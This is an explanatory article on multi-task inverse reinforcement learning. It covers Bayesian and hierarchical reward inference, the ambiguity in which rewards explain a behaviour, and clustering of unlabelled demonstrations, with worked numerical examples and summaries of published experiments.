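# Inverse reinforcement learning across several tasks: how reward inferences share structure, and why systematic human biases were left out

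## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what changes when there are several tasks?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), mention two uses: estimating taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS records, and estimating patients' preferences in order to time liver transplants from living donors.

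A reward function is useful because it still applies when circumstances change. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rail operator shutting a line. Commuters re-route according to how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, so an estimate of those preferences is a better guide to their new routes than a record of their old ones.

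The people in such records usually differ from one another, and the same person wants different things on different days. Multi-task IRL infers several reward functions together and lets each inference inform the others. Its standard methods treat people's mistakes as random, but people also err in consistent directions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that earlier work on several tasks had not set out to find these consistent errors.

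### One decision problem

IRL models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a starting state, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

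Suppose someone leaves an office at lunchtime and comes to a junction. On the left is a café. On the right is a corridor, which ends at a landing with two doors, one to a library and one to a storeroom. The trip is over once the person enters a room. Let the café be worth 1 to this person, the library 2, the storeroom 0 and the walk down the corridor 0, with γ = 0.9. (Every move succeeds here. In the test problems that researchers use, moves often fail and send the agent sideways.)

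A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. To find the best policy, one computes the value Q∗(s,a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on:

Q∗(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q∗(s′,a′)

At the landing, the library has value 2 and the storeroom 0. At the junction, the café has value 1, and the corridor has value 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the library is one step further away. The optimal policy is to go right and enter the library.

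### Why one task leaves the reward open

In IRL, the observer does not know the reward and infers it from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Suppose the observer sees this person walk to the library every day. Rewards of 1 for the café and 2 for the library would explain this, but so would 0 and 1, or −5 and 100. A reward of zero everywhere would also explain it, because every action would then earn the same and all behaviour would be optimal.

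Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They addressed it with a heuristic, preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces IRL as inherently ill-posed because infinitely many rewards fit the observed behavior.

Even without trivial answers like the all-zero reward, several reward functions can explain the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give a four-state example in which the expert's chosen action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4, and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of those three states could reasonably explain the choice. They concluded that the output should be a probability distribution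 over reward functions, because a single best guess loses information.

### Two models of an imperfect demonstrator

Real demonstrators do not always take the best action, so the observer needs a model of how they go wrong. Ramachandran and Amir make better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a|s) = exp(η Q∗(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(η Q∗(s,a′))

This is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and η is the rationality coefficient. At η = 0 the person in the example tosses a coin at the junction. At η = 1 they take the corridor 69% of the time, and at η = 5 about 98%. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded steps gives the likelihood of the demonstrations under a candidate reward. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with a prior:

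P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The prior is what the observer believes about the reward before seeing the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior when a few goal states probably have large ones. To multiply the probabilities of the individual steps, the observer must also assume that the demonstrator is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and follows the same policy throughout.

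In this model, the probability of a mistake depends only on how much reward it loses, and falls as that loss grows. Each mistake is independent of the others. The all-zero reward also becomes a poor explanation of the behaviour, because it now predicts that every option is equally likely. Twenty right turns in a row have a probability of about one in a million under it, compared with roughly 0.7 under the original rewards with η = 5. However, doubling every reward and halving η produces the same behaviour, so choices alone cannot determine both the scale of the rewards and the person's reliability.

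The other standard model, from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R(s,a) = θ·F(s,a). For a driver, the features might be speed, lane and collisions. A policy's expected total reward is then the dot product of θ and its expected discounted feature counts. In feature matching, the learner looks for a policy with the same expected discounted feature counts as the demonstrator, because that policy earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are.

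Many policies can match the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues, working with noisy records of real driving and navigation, chose the most random of these policies in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), because anything less random would assume a pattern for which there is no evidence. Maximum causal entropy IRL later refined this method by measuring the randomness of each action given only what the demonstrator could know at that moment. Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the change matters because the original version weights whole trajectories by their reward. In an uncertain environment, it therefore models the demonstrator as risk-seeking, taking a dangerous shortcut because a lucky outcome would bring a high reward.

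The policy that solves the causal problem has this form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))

Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_soft(s,a)

These are the soft Bellman equations, which replace the ordinary maximum over actions with a smoothed maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In the lunchtime example, the value of the landing rises from 2 to log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13, and the probability of taking the corridor rises from 69% to 71%. The landing's value is higher because this demonstrator earns a bonus for randomising at future choices as well as the present one. In the Boltzmann likelihood, noise enters only at the current choice, and the values assume perfect play afterwards.

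The algorithm starts with a guess for the weights θ and improves it repeatedly. In each round, it solves the soft Bellman equations, compares the resulting feature counts with the demonstrator's, and raises the weights on features that the demonstrator collects more often than the model predicts. This procedure also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the soft equations have exactly one solution whenever γ is below 1, although Gleave and Habryka (2018) had cautioned in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they can have several.

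Gleave and Toyer interpret the bonus for randomness as a way to treat poor actions as random mistakes. Kang offers another interpretation, based on a model econometricians have long used. In that model, people choose perfectly, but each option's appeal is subject to momentary shocks that only the chooser can see. If the shocks are suitably scaled, this model predicts the same behaviour as the maximum-entropy model, so researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether an odd lunchtime trip to the storeroom was a mistake or a passing whim.

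Even perfect knowledge of this noisy policy does not pin down the reward. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state and change the reward as follows:

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

Kang proves that these changes leave the policy unchanged, and credits earlier researchers with the converse, that no other changes do so for a fixed environment and discount factor. Setting Φ to 1 at the landing and 0 elsewhere gives the walk down the corridor a reward of −0.9 and makes the library worth 3 and the storeroom worth 1. The corridor's value at the junction is still −0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.8.

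An observer in this building therefore cannot tell someone who likes the library moderately from someone who likes it a lot and hates the walk. The two would behave differently if a new door led straight from the junction to the library. With η = 1, the person would choose the new door over the café 73% of the time under the original rewards and 88% of the time under the altered ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that demonstrations from one fixed MDP are consistent with a whole family of rewards, and that this family depends on the MDP.

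### The reward and the planner

Both models use a fixed account of how people turn wants into actions. Shah and colleagues treat that account as a separate object called the planner. A planner D takes a world model w and a reward function R and returns a policy, π = D(w, R). Noisy rationality is one possible planner.

Other planners have systematic biases, meaning that they err in a consistent direction. Shah and colleagues illustrate several in a small navigation problem where moves sometimes slip sideways. An overconfident agent takes the shortest path past a dangerous region because it underestimates the chance of slipping, while an underconfident one makes a needless detour. A short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby without noticing the larger one beyond it. An agent whose preferences shift with time sets out for the large reward but takes the small one when it gets close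 to it.

Suppose the person at the lunchtime junction looks only one step ahead. The café offers a reward of 1 immediately and the corridor offers 0, so they go to the café every day, even though they value the library twice as much. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that they prefer the café, and will become more certain of this after another hundred trips.

Random noise does much less harm than systematic bias. A far-sighted person with η = 1 also goes to the café 31% of the time, but over a long record an observer can infer the right ranking from the 69–31 split. More data from the same junction reduces errors due to noise, but it makes the observer more confident in mistakes caused by bias.

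Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. It would be absurd to infer that the student enjoys losing sleep for a deadline and then missing it. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so it can't represent a systematic underestimate. Loosening the assumptions about the planner creates another problem, because with no restrictions on the planner, any behaviour fits any reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

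The early Bayesian work already included a biased demonstrator, though it did not try to detect the bias. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two simulated agents, one of which maximised reward over only the next k steps, with k slightly below the full horizon. Their method recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's did for that agent too, although η was the only parameter in its likelihood that could account for the short-sightedness. The result shows that the method has some tolerance of mild short-sightedness, but not that it can detect it.

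### Several tasks at once

In Gleave and Habryka's version of the multi-task problem, the tasks share their states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Each task i has its own reward function R_i and its own demonstrations. The tasks can be different jobs done by one person, such as grasping different kinds of container, or nominally the same job done by several people with their own preferences and styles, so "task" here means "reward function". Shah and colleagues also let the world model vary from task to task, but keep the planner fixed.

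Different people can vary in skill as well as in preferences, a complication that may not arise when one person does several jobs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study data from several demonstrators who are imperfect to different degrees, and require a stated level of suboptimality for each one. An observer who ignores these differences will wrongly attribute some of the gap in skill to differences in reward.

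Demonstrations may or may not be labeled by task. Gleave and Habryka assume that all demonstrations of a task share a tag, so the observer knows which ones belong together and has only the rewards to infer. Choi and Kim drop the tag, so the observer does not know who produced each trajectory or how many distinct reward functions are behind them. They assume only that the reward stays fixed within a trajectory. The observer must then infer the grouping and the rewards together, and an error in one can cause errors in the other.

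Two simple strategies need no theory of how tasks relate. One is to run single-task IRL on each task separately, but this ignores evidence from the other tasks. At the junction, for example, someone who always turns left never reaches the landing, so their own record gives no evidence of whether they would choose the library or the storeroom. Everyone else's record may show that hardly anybody wants the storeroom, but separate fitting doesn't use that information.

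The opposite strategy is to pool all the demonstrations and fit one reward. Suppose two people both have η = 1 and make equal numbers of trips. One values the café at 1 and the library at 2, and turns right 69% of the time. The other has those values reversed and turns right 25% of the time. Right turns make up 47% of the pooled trips, so the fitted reward makes the two directions nearly equal, with the café slightly ahead, and describes neither person.

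The usual measure of the damage is the expected value difference, which Choi and Kim define as

EVD = | V(π_R; R) − V(π_R̂; R) |

Here R is the true reward, R̂ is the inferred one, π_R and π_R̂ are the optimal policies for each, and V(π; R) is the value of following π under R. The optimal policy for the pooled reward is to go to the café. The library-lover gets 1 from that policy but could have had 1.8, so the expected value difference is 0.8. For the café-lover the difference is zero, although the inferred reward is wrong about them too. The measure detects an error in the reward only when the error changes the optimal behaviour in the given environment, so the altered reward with the corridor penalty and the library worth 3 would also score zero. Ramachandran and Amir's "policy loss" applies the same idea state by state.

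Gleave and Habryka tested both simple strategies on a 9×9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Reward function A favours silver and is neutral about gold, B is the reverse, and A+B favours both. All three assign the same values to dirt, grass and lava. The learner was not told each cell's type, so it had to infer a value for every cell separately. Fitted to each task separately, maximum causal entropy IRL needed at least 50 trajectories to find a good policy even in the best of five runs, and after 100 trajectories several runs still earned negative total reward. Presumably it needed much of this data to learn about the dirt, grass and lava cells, which the other tasks' demonstrations already gave information about.

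Pooling did worse on A and B. It fitted a single reward to the few trajectories from the target task plus 1,000 from each of the other two tasks. Taking the best of five runs, as before, that reward never led to a positive total on A or B. It did well on A+B, but only because behaviour that is optimal for A or B is nearly optimal there too. Human biases did not cause the failure, because the demonstrations came from the same planner that the learner assumed.

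Tran and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale and explained its cause more clearly. A demonstrator who reliably picks the best action reveals more with each choice, but visits fewer states, than one who picks more randomly. This trade-off is unavoidable with a single task, but with several, demonstrations from some tasks can fill gaps in others. The experiments used simulated driving, navigation and content recommendation, with 128 tasks and 500 decisions from each. They measured how well inferred rewards correlated with true ones in states that a task's own demonstrations had missed but other tasks' had covered. Fitting each task separately gave correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 in the three domains. A method that keeps a distinct reward for each task, but builds the choice probabilities of all of them from a few shared components, gave 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78.

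Naive pooling also did poorly there, because it gains coverage only by ignoring the differences between tasks. In the driving domain, fitting each task separately nearly caught up once each task supplied 10,000 decisions. In the other two domains the gap persisted, because a task's own demonstrations never reached some states, however many decisions were recorded.

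## How does a Bayesian model let one task inform another?

A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise between fitting each task separately and pooling all the demonstrations. Each task has its own reward function, but the model treats these functions as draws from one population. The observer starts unsure what that population looks like and learns about it from all the demonstrations.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, built such a model for two uses. One is learning from several teachers who attempt the same problem but have different preferences about how to solve it. The other is analysing behavioural experiments to learn what motivates each human or animal subject.

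### Learning the prior from all the tasks

The person who always turns left to the café never shows whether they prefer the library or the storeroom. Suppose the observer thinks two populations are equally likely, one where 90% of people prefer the library and one where only half do. Before looking at anyone else, the observer gives the café-goer a 70% chance of preferring the library.

Suppose ten colleagues all prefer the library, and each has a record long enough to leave no doubt. Ten such colleagues are about 357 times as likely in a population that is 90% library-lovers as in an evenly split one, so the observer's estimate that the café-goer prefers the library rises from 70% to 90%.

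The café-goer's own behaviour can still override this inference from the group, which has the most influence when a person has revealed little about themselves. Suppose everyone values their preferred room at 2 and the other at 0, with a rationality coefficient of 1, and so enters the preferred room 88% of the time. If the café-goer enters the storeroom once, the 90% probability drops to 55%. After three such trips in a row, it is about 2%.

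The colleagues matter here only because the observer was unsure about the population. If the observer had fixed the chance at 70% in advance, the ten records would have left it at 70%. The same holds in general. For a known prior φ and M tasks, the posterior splits into one factor per task:

P(R_1, …, R_M | all demonstrations, φ) = Π_i P(R_i | demonstrations of task i, φ)

Each factor contains data from only one task. To connect the tasks, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf treat φ as unknown and give it a prior, called a hyperprior. They keep a distribution over possible values of φ, so with only a few tasks the observer stays suitably unsure about the population. Empirical Bayes, a simpler option, would instead choose the single φ that best fits the data.

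In the model, φ is a joint distribution over rewards and policies, because each task has one reward and one policy. The model can link the reward to the policy in two ways.

### Reward first, then policy

The reward-policy prior starts with the reward and derives the behaviour from it. In the form that they give as an example, each task i follows these steps:

R_i ~ Dirichlet(α)

η_i ~ Gamma(g₁, g₂)

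π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(η_i Q∗_i(s,a))

The last line is the Boltzmann model again, with Q∗_i computed from R_i. All tasks share the unknown parameters α, g₁ and g₂. Each task has its own rationality coefficient η_i, so one teacher can be more reliable than another. The observer also learns how reliable teachers tend to be.

A Dirichlet distribution generates lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Here each number is the reward of one state, and α controls which states tend to get more and whether the reward is concentrated or spread out. The lunchtime rewards of 1, 2 and 0 become 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and η has to triple to give the same choices. Because the total is fixed, we can no longer double every reward and halve η. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider this an advantage over the prior in their earlier single-task work, which gave each state's reward an independent Beta distribution.

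The separation is not complete, though. In a discounted problem that never ends, adding the same amount to every state's reward changes no choices. Rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with η = 4 predict the same behaviour as rewards of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27 with η = 8, because the differences between states have halved and η has doubled. Both sets of rewards add up to 1, apart from rounding. The two explanations fit any data equally well, so only the priors on α and η can favour one over the other.

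The simplest algorithm draws K complete guesses from the prior. For each guess it draws the shared parameters, then a reward and a rationality coefficient for every task. It solves each task's decision problem to get Q∗ and computes p_i, the probability of the actions in that task's demonstration. The weight of guess k is

q_k = Π_i p_i^(k) / Σ_j Π_i p_i^(j)

and the estimated reward for a task is the average of its sampled rewards under these weights. The product over tasks is where one task informs another. A guess about the population gets a high weight only if the rewards drawn from it explain everybody's behaviour.

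That product also makes the algorithm inefficient. If one random reward in ten explains a given task fairly well, only about one guess in 10²⁰ does so for twenty tasks at once. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which can keep the parts of a guess that already work. It proposes changes to the current guess and accepts or rejects each one according to how it affects the posterior probability.

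### Policy first, then reward

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf called the Boltzmann formula "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their policy-optimality prior replaces it with a belief about how much value the demonstrator's policy loses compared with the best policy, without specifying how the mistakes arise.

The procedure begins with a posterior over policies, which needs no reward function at all. Karlsson (2014), in *Learning to Play Games from Multiple Imperfect Teachers*, a master's thesis that implemented the method, did this by counting. Each state has a Dirichlet distribution over actions, and every observed action adds one to its count. The algorithm draws K policies from this posterior. It then takes a finite set of candidate rewards and computes the loss of each policy π under each reward R:

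L(π,R) = max_s [V∗(s;R) − V^π(s;R)]

V∗(s;R) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and V^π(s;R) is the value of following π from there. The results form a matrix with one row per policy and one column per reward. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward if its loss is below ε.

The observer also supplies a prior β over ε. An exponential prior with rate b, for example, puts probability exp(−bε₁) − exp(−bε₂) on the interval from ε₁ to ε₂. For each value of ε, the method divides the probability equally among the candidate rewards for which the policy is ε-optimal. (It can also use unequal shares, if some rewards are more plausible to begin with.) Averaging over ε and over the K sampled policies gives the posterior:

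P(R | demonstrations) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k ∫ 1[L(π_k,R) < ε] / N(π_k,ε) dβ(ε)

Here 1[·] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and N(π_k,ε) is the number of candidates that satisfy it. The integral is easy to compute because N changes only at the values in the loss matrix.

Suppose one sampled policy for the lunchtime problem takes the corridor 70% of the time and, at the landing, enters the library 90% of the time. With b = 2, the method weights the candidates as follows. The last column repeats the calculation after adding a candidate reward that is zero everywhere.

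| Value of café, library, storeroom | Loss | Weight | Weight with the zero reward included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.37 | 79% | 21% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 19% | 6% |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1.80 | 2% | 1% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | – | 73% |

(In the third column no candidate has a loss below 0.37, so the calculation ignores that part of β and rescales the rest.)

The ranking of the three informative rewards is sensible. But the all-zero reward, which was a poor explanation under the Boltzmann likelihood, ranks first again because its loss is always zero. Nearly flat rewards have a smaller advantage because their loss is always low. Since the loss does not rule out such rewards, either the candidate set must include few of them or the prior must give them low probability.

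Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the policy-first order but changed the measure of suboptimality. Their "policy stability gap" compares the sampled policy with the softmax response to its own action values, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the reward is zero, the softmax response chooses actions uniformly at random, so a policy with clear preferences has a large gap and the zero reward loses its advantage. The drawback is that suboptimality is again measured against the softmax formula. Both measures record only the size of a mistake and not its direction, which limits what they can reveal about systematic bias.

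It is less clear how the policy-optimality prior shares information between tasks. The published algorithm draws shared parameters from the hyperprior, draws each task's policies given that task's own demonstrations, and computes a separate reward posterior for each task. It has no equivalent of q_k, the weight that is higher for guesses that better explain all the tasks. The general model would allow such a weighting step, but the algorithm as written never updates its estimate of the population.

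Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a sampling theorem for the policy-optimality procedure. If the set of candidate rewards is finite and every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated value function V̂ satisfies

E‖V_R − V̂_R‖∞ ≤ (2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

where ‖·‖∞ means the largest error over all states. The estimate is an average over K independent samples, each of which lies in a range of width 1/(1 − γ), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expectation. With γ = 0.95, values can be as high as 20. Ten thousand sampled policies bring the bound down to 0.70, and a bound of 0.1 takes nearly 600,000.

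The bound covers only the error from using a finite number of samples. It does not limit the distance between the inferred reward and the demonstrator's true one, which depends on the demonstrations and the priors. It also does not apply directly when the set of possible rewards is infinite, as with a Dirichlet prior. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf mention covering an infinite set with a fine grid and assuming some smoothness, but they do not work this out. The proof also has a gap, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to one point at a time and then states the result for the worst point, which would normally require an extra term for the number of points.

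### What the experiments showed

The 2011 experiments used only simulated demonstrators. The first problem was a chain, a row of states in which an agent does best by passing up a small reward at one end for a larger one at the other. With five states and γ = 0.95, Metropolis–Hastings did slightly better than drawing guesses from the prior. The demonstrator was still learning the problem and explored at random 1% of the time, so it did not quite match the fixed Boltzmann policy that the reward-policy prior assumes.

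To test the value of several tasks, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew chain rewards from a Dirichlet distribution and used 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks, keeping the total number of demonstrations at 10. They compared the reward-policy prior with an imitator, which copies the demonstrated behaviour without inferring a reward. The hierarchical model's advantage grew with the number of tasks. This is limited evidence for sharing, because ten tasks leave only one demonstration each, which badly hurts an imitator. A Bayesian method that treated every task separately might also have outperformed it.

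They used the chain again to compare the two priors on a single task with long demonstrations, of 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The policy-optimality prior consistently beat the imitator, while the simple sampler for the reward-policy prior converged slowly. With so much data, the posterior over policies is already close to the demonstrator's policy, so sampling from it directly is much more efficient than drawing guesses from the reward-policy prior, which find a good explanation only by chance. However, this result covers only one task, and all of the paper's multi-task evidence concerns the reward-policy prior.

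The more informative test used randomly generated decision problems, with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task. The rationality coefficient varied from 2 to 8. The main comparison was with a flat model, an earlier method by the same researchers, which assumes that all the demonstrations share one reward. The hierarchical model clearly outperformed it. Even the flat model found better policies than the noisy demonstrators used, because acting optimally for a roughly correct reward removes the demonstrators' random errors.

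The hierarchical model's advantage over the flat model also grew with the number of tasks, with the coefficient fixed at 8. Each task still had only one short demonstration, so any improvement in the hierarchical model had to come from a better estimate of the population. The gap also grew partly because the flat model slowly got worse as it had to fit a single reward to more tasks with different rewards.

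The conditions were favourable because the simulated tasks came from the same kind of hierarchy that the model assumed, with Dirichlet rewards and Boltzmann demonstrators. The experiments show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but they do not show how well it would work with people.

Karlsson tested the policy-optimality prior on the first of its intended uses, learning from several teachers. In a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, five simulated experts each pursued a shared reward plus their own random distortion. Karlsson inferred each expert's reward separately and averaged the five. A policy optimal for the average scored higher on the shared reward than any of the experts. When the experts had the same reward and differed only in how noisily they acted, the average was no better than the best individual estimate.

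Karlsson got a similar result in tic-tac-toe with three experts, each blind to some features of the board, such as threats or corners. These gains come from averaging out independent distortions in the teachers' rewards, so those rewards must centre on the one that matters. If all the teachers shared a distortion, averaging would not remove it.

### Why the method stayed small

Gleave and Habryka credit the 2011 work with a solid theoretical basis for multi-task IRL, but object that the inference is intractable even for moderately sized problems with finitely many states. Planning takes the most computation. To score one candidate reward, the algorithm has to solve a whole decision problem to work out how a demonstrator would act under that reward. With 20 tasks and 10,000 candidates for each, the simple sampler for the reward-policy prior solves 200,000 decision problems, and most of those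 candidates will explain the data badly.

The policy-optimality prior replaces that search with an enumeration of candidate rewards. Karlsson used only 20 at first. Increasing the number to 60 reduced the losses, and increasing it to 120 made no further difference. But allowing just three reward levels in each of 20 states gives about 3.5 billion candidates. Karlsson found the enumeration slow and the results sensitive to tuning, partly because choosing β requires knowing roughly how large the values in a problem are.

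Tic-tac-toe has 19,683 possible board codes, so Karlsson described each position by 13 features and approximated the value functions from sampled games. This made the inference feasible but required choosing the features by hand.

Later work has reduced the computation needed for planning. Villin and Dimitrakakis calculate their gap using only the action values of the sampled policy, so they do not need to compute an optimal policy. They applied it to a simulated kitchen with 3,420 states, where they left out their own Boltzmann-likelihood method because it would have taken too much computation. Their model combines evidence about the same cook from shifts with different partners. But the priors on rewards are fixed in advance, so inferring one cook's tastes does not change the prior for cooks in general.

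Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the inner planning loop by training one neural network for the reward posterior and another for the policy at the same time. They applied this method, AVRIL, to medical records and simulated control problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that its uncertainty estimates were poor. On 100 small grids, its 90% credible intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. That would be a serious fault in a hierarchical model, where a task's uncertainty determines how much its reward estimate draws on the other tasks.

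Bajgar and colleagues' own method, QVIRL, covered the true reward 90% of the time on the same grids. It represents uncertainty about the optimal action values Q∗ and derives the reward from them by rearranging the equation that defines Q∗. This takes one step, whereas computing action values from rewards requires solving the equation for all states together. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen images, using 20 demonstrations per game. It averaged 19.7 points at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no distribution over rewards.

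QVIRL handles one task at a time with a fixed prior. Bayesian work on several rewards has used much smaller problems. For instance, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) used a 10×10 grid, and its parallel sampler was up to 4.79 times faster but much worse at grouping the demonstrations. QVIRL's training objective has a separate term that penalises distance from the reward prior, so in principle one could learn that prior jointly from many tasks. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hierarchical version at QVIRL's scale.

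## What if nobody says which demonstration belongs to which task?

The hierarchical models require each demonstration to be labelled with its task, but often nobody has recorded this. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the example of a driver who drives carefully to the shops one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Their intended application was surveillance. At a train station, for example, travellers buy tickets and go to their trains, while people picking up passengers wait where others can see them.

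Without task labels, the observer has to infer the groups of demonstrations and their rewards together. If it already knew the groups, it could run ordinary IRL on each one, and if it knew the rewards, it would only have to match each trajectory to the reward that best explains it.

### Clustering with a fixed number of rewards

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure that alternates between the two problems. The observer chooses a number of clusters K and starts with random reward weights θ_j for each. The first step computes the probability that trajectory i belongs to cluster j:

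z_ij = ρ_j P(trajectory i | θ_j) / Σ_l ρ_l P(trajectory i | θ_l)

Here ρ_j is the estimated share of trajectories in cluster j, and P is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the actions along the trajectory. The second step sets ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all trajectories, then refits each θ_j by single-reward IRL, weighting trajectory i by z_ij. A trajectory that is 70% likely to belong to one cluster and 30% likely to belong to another therefore contributes to both reward estimates.

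The first test of the clustering used a 5×5 grid with puddles. It included five trajectories from a simulated expert that avoided the puddles on the way to a goal and seven from another that ignored them. With the number of clusters, K, set to 5, the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies of them, and it split ambiguous trajectories between clusters.

In the second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, such as a "student" who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road. The learner grouped these drives into clusters (K = 6), then was given a new drive in the student style and had to drive the same way. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found that using the clusters worked better than learning from the new drive alone or pooling all the drives under one reward.

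EM requires the observer to choose K, and it can settle on a bad grouping that no small change improves. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) addresses the second problem by clustering the demonstrations by their features and starting EM from those groups.

### Letting the data set the number

Choi and Kim removed the need to choose K by using a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that infers the number of clusters from the data. The model assumes that the trajectories arise as follows:

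1. Each trajectory joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of trajectories already there, or starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a number α, the concentration parameter.
2. Each new cluster draws a reward function from a fixed prior. In the main version, each reward weight comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. The demonstrator produces the trajectory by acting noisily rationally for the cluster's reward.

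A larger α raises the expected number of clusters. With α = 1, that number is about 2.6 for seven trajectories and 5.2 for a hundred, before any behaviour is observed.

Suppose the observer has put six lunchtime trips into two clusters and now considers a seventh. Four trips belong to library-lovers, who value the café, library and storeroom at 1, 2 and 0. Two belong to café-lovers, who value them at 2, 1 and 0. With α = 1, the prior weights are 4/7 for the library-lovers, 2/7 for the café-lovers and 1/7 for a new cluster. The new cluster's reward, drawn from the prior, is 1, 0 and 2, which favours the storeroom. The observer multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the seventh trip under that cluster's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. η is 1 throughout, and the percentages are rounded.

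| | Library-lovers | Café-lovers | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Likelihood of a trip to the café | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Probability after a trip to the café | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Likelihood of a trip to the storeroom | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Probability after a trip to the storeroom | 31% | 13% | 57% |

One trip to the café is just enough evidence to outweigh the larger number of library-lovers. A single trip to the storeroom leaves a lot of doubt, but three in a row in the same trajectory would raise the new cluster's probability to 99%.

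Choi and Kim's algorithm reaches such probabilities by sampling, with two alternating Metropolis–Hastings updates. The first update goes through the trajectories one at a time. It removes a trajectory from the counts, proposes a cluster using only the prior weights, and draws a reward from the prior if the proposed cluster is new. It then moves the trajectory with probability

min{1, P(trajectory | proposed reward) / P(trajectory | current reward)}

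Suppose the trip to the café is currently assigned to the library-lovers. The algorithm proposes moving it to the café-lovers 2/7 of the time and always accepts, because the trip is 2.4 times as likely under their reward. It proposes the reverse move 4/7 of the time but accepts only 41% of those proposals. Over many rounds, the time the trip spends in each of the two clusters becomes proportional to prior weight times likelihood, as in the table. But the 57% for the storeroom trip depends on a lucky draw of the new cluster's reward. In the long run, the new cluster's share reflects an average over all the rewards the prior could supply, and most of them explain that trip less well.

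The second update improves each cluster's reward r_k, given the trajectories currently assigned to it. It proposes

r∗ = r_k + (τ²/2) ∇ log f(r_k) + τε

where f(r) is the likelihood of the cluster's trajectories under r times the prior probability of r, τ is a step size and ε is random noise. The gradient moves the reward towards a better explanation, and the noise lets the sampler explore alternatives. An acceptance test corrects for the uphill push, so the samples still follow the posterior. EM solves a complete IRL problem for every cluster in every round, whereas this update takes one step. In Choi and Kim's gridworld it converged in much less computing time.

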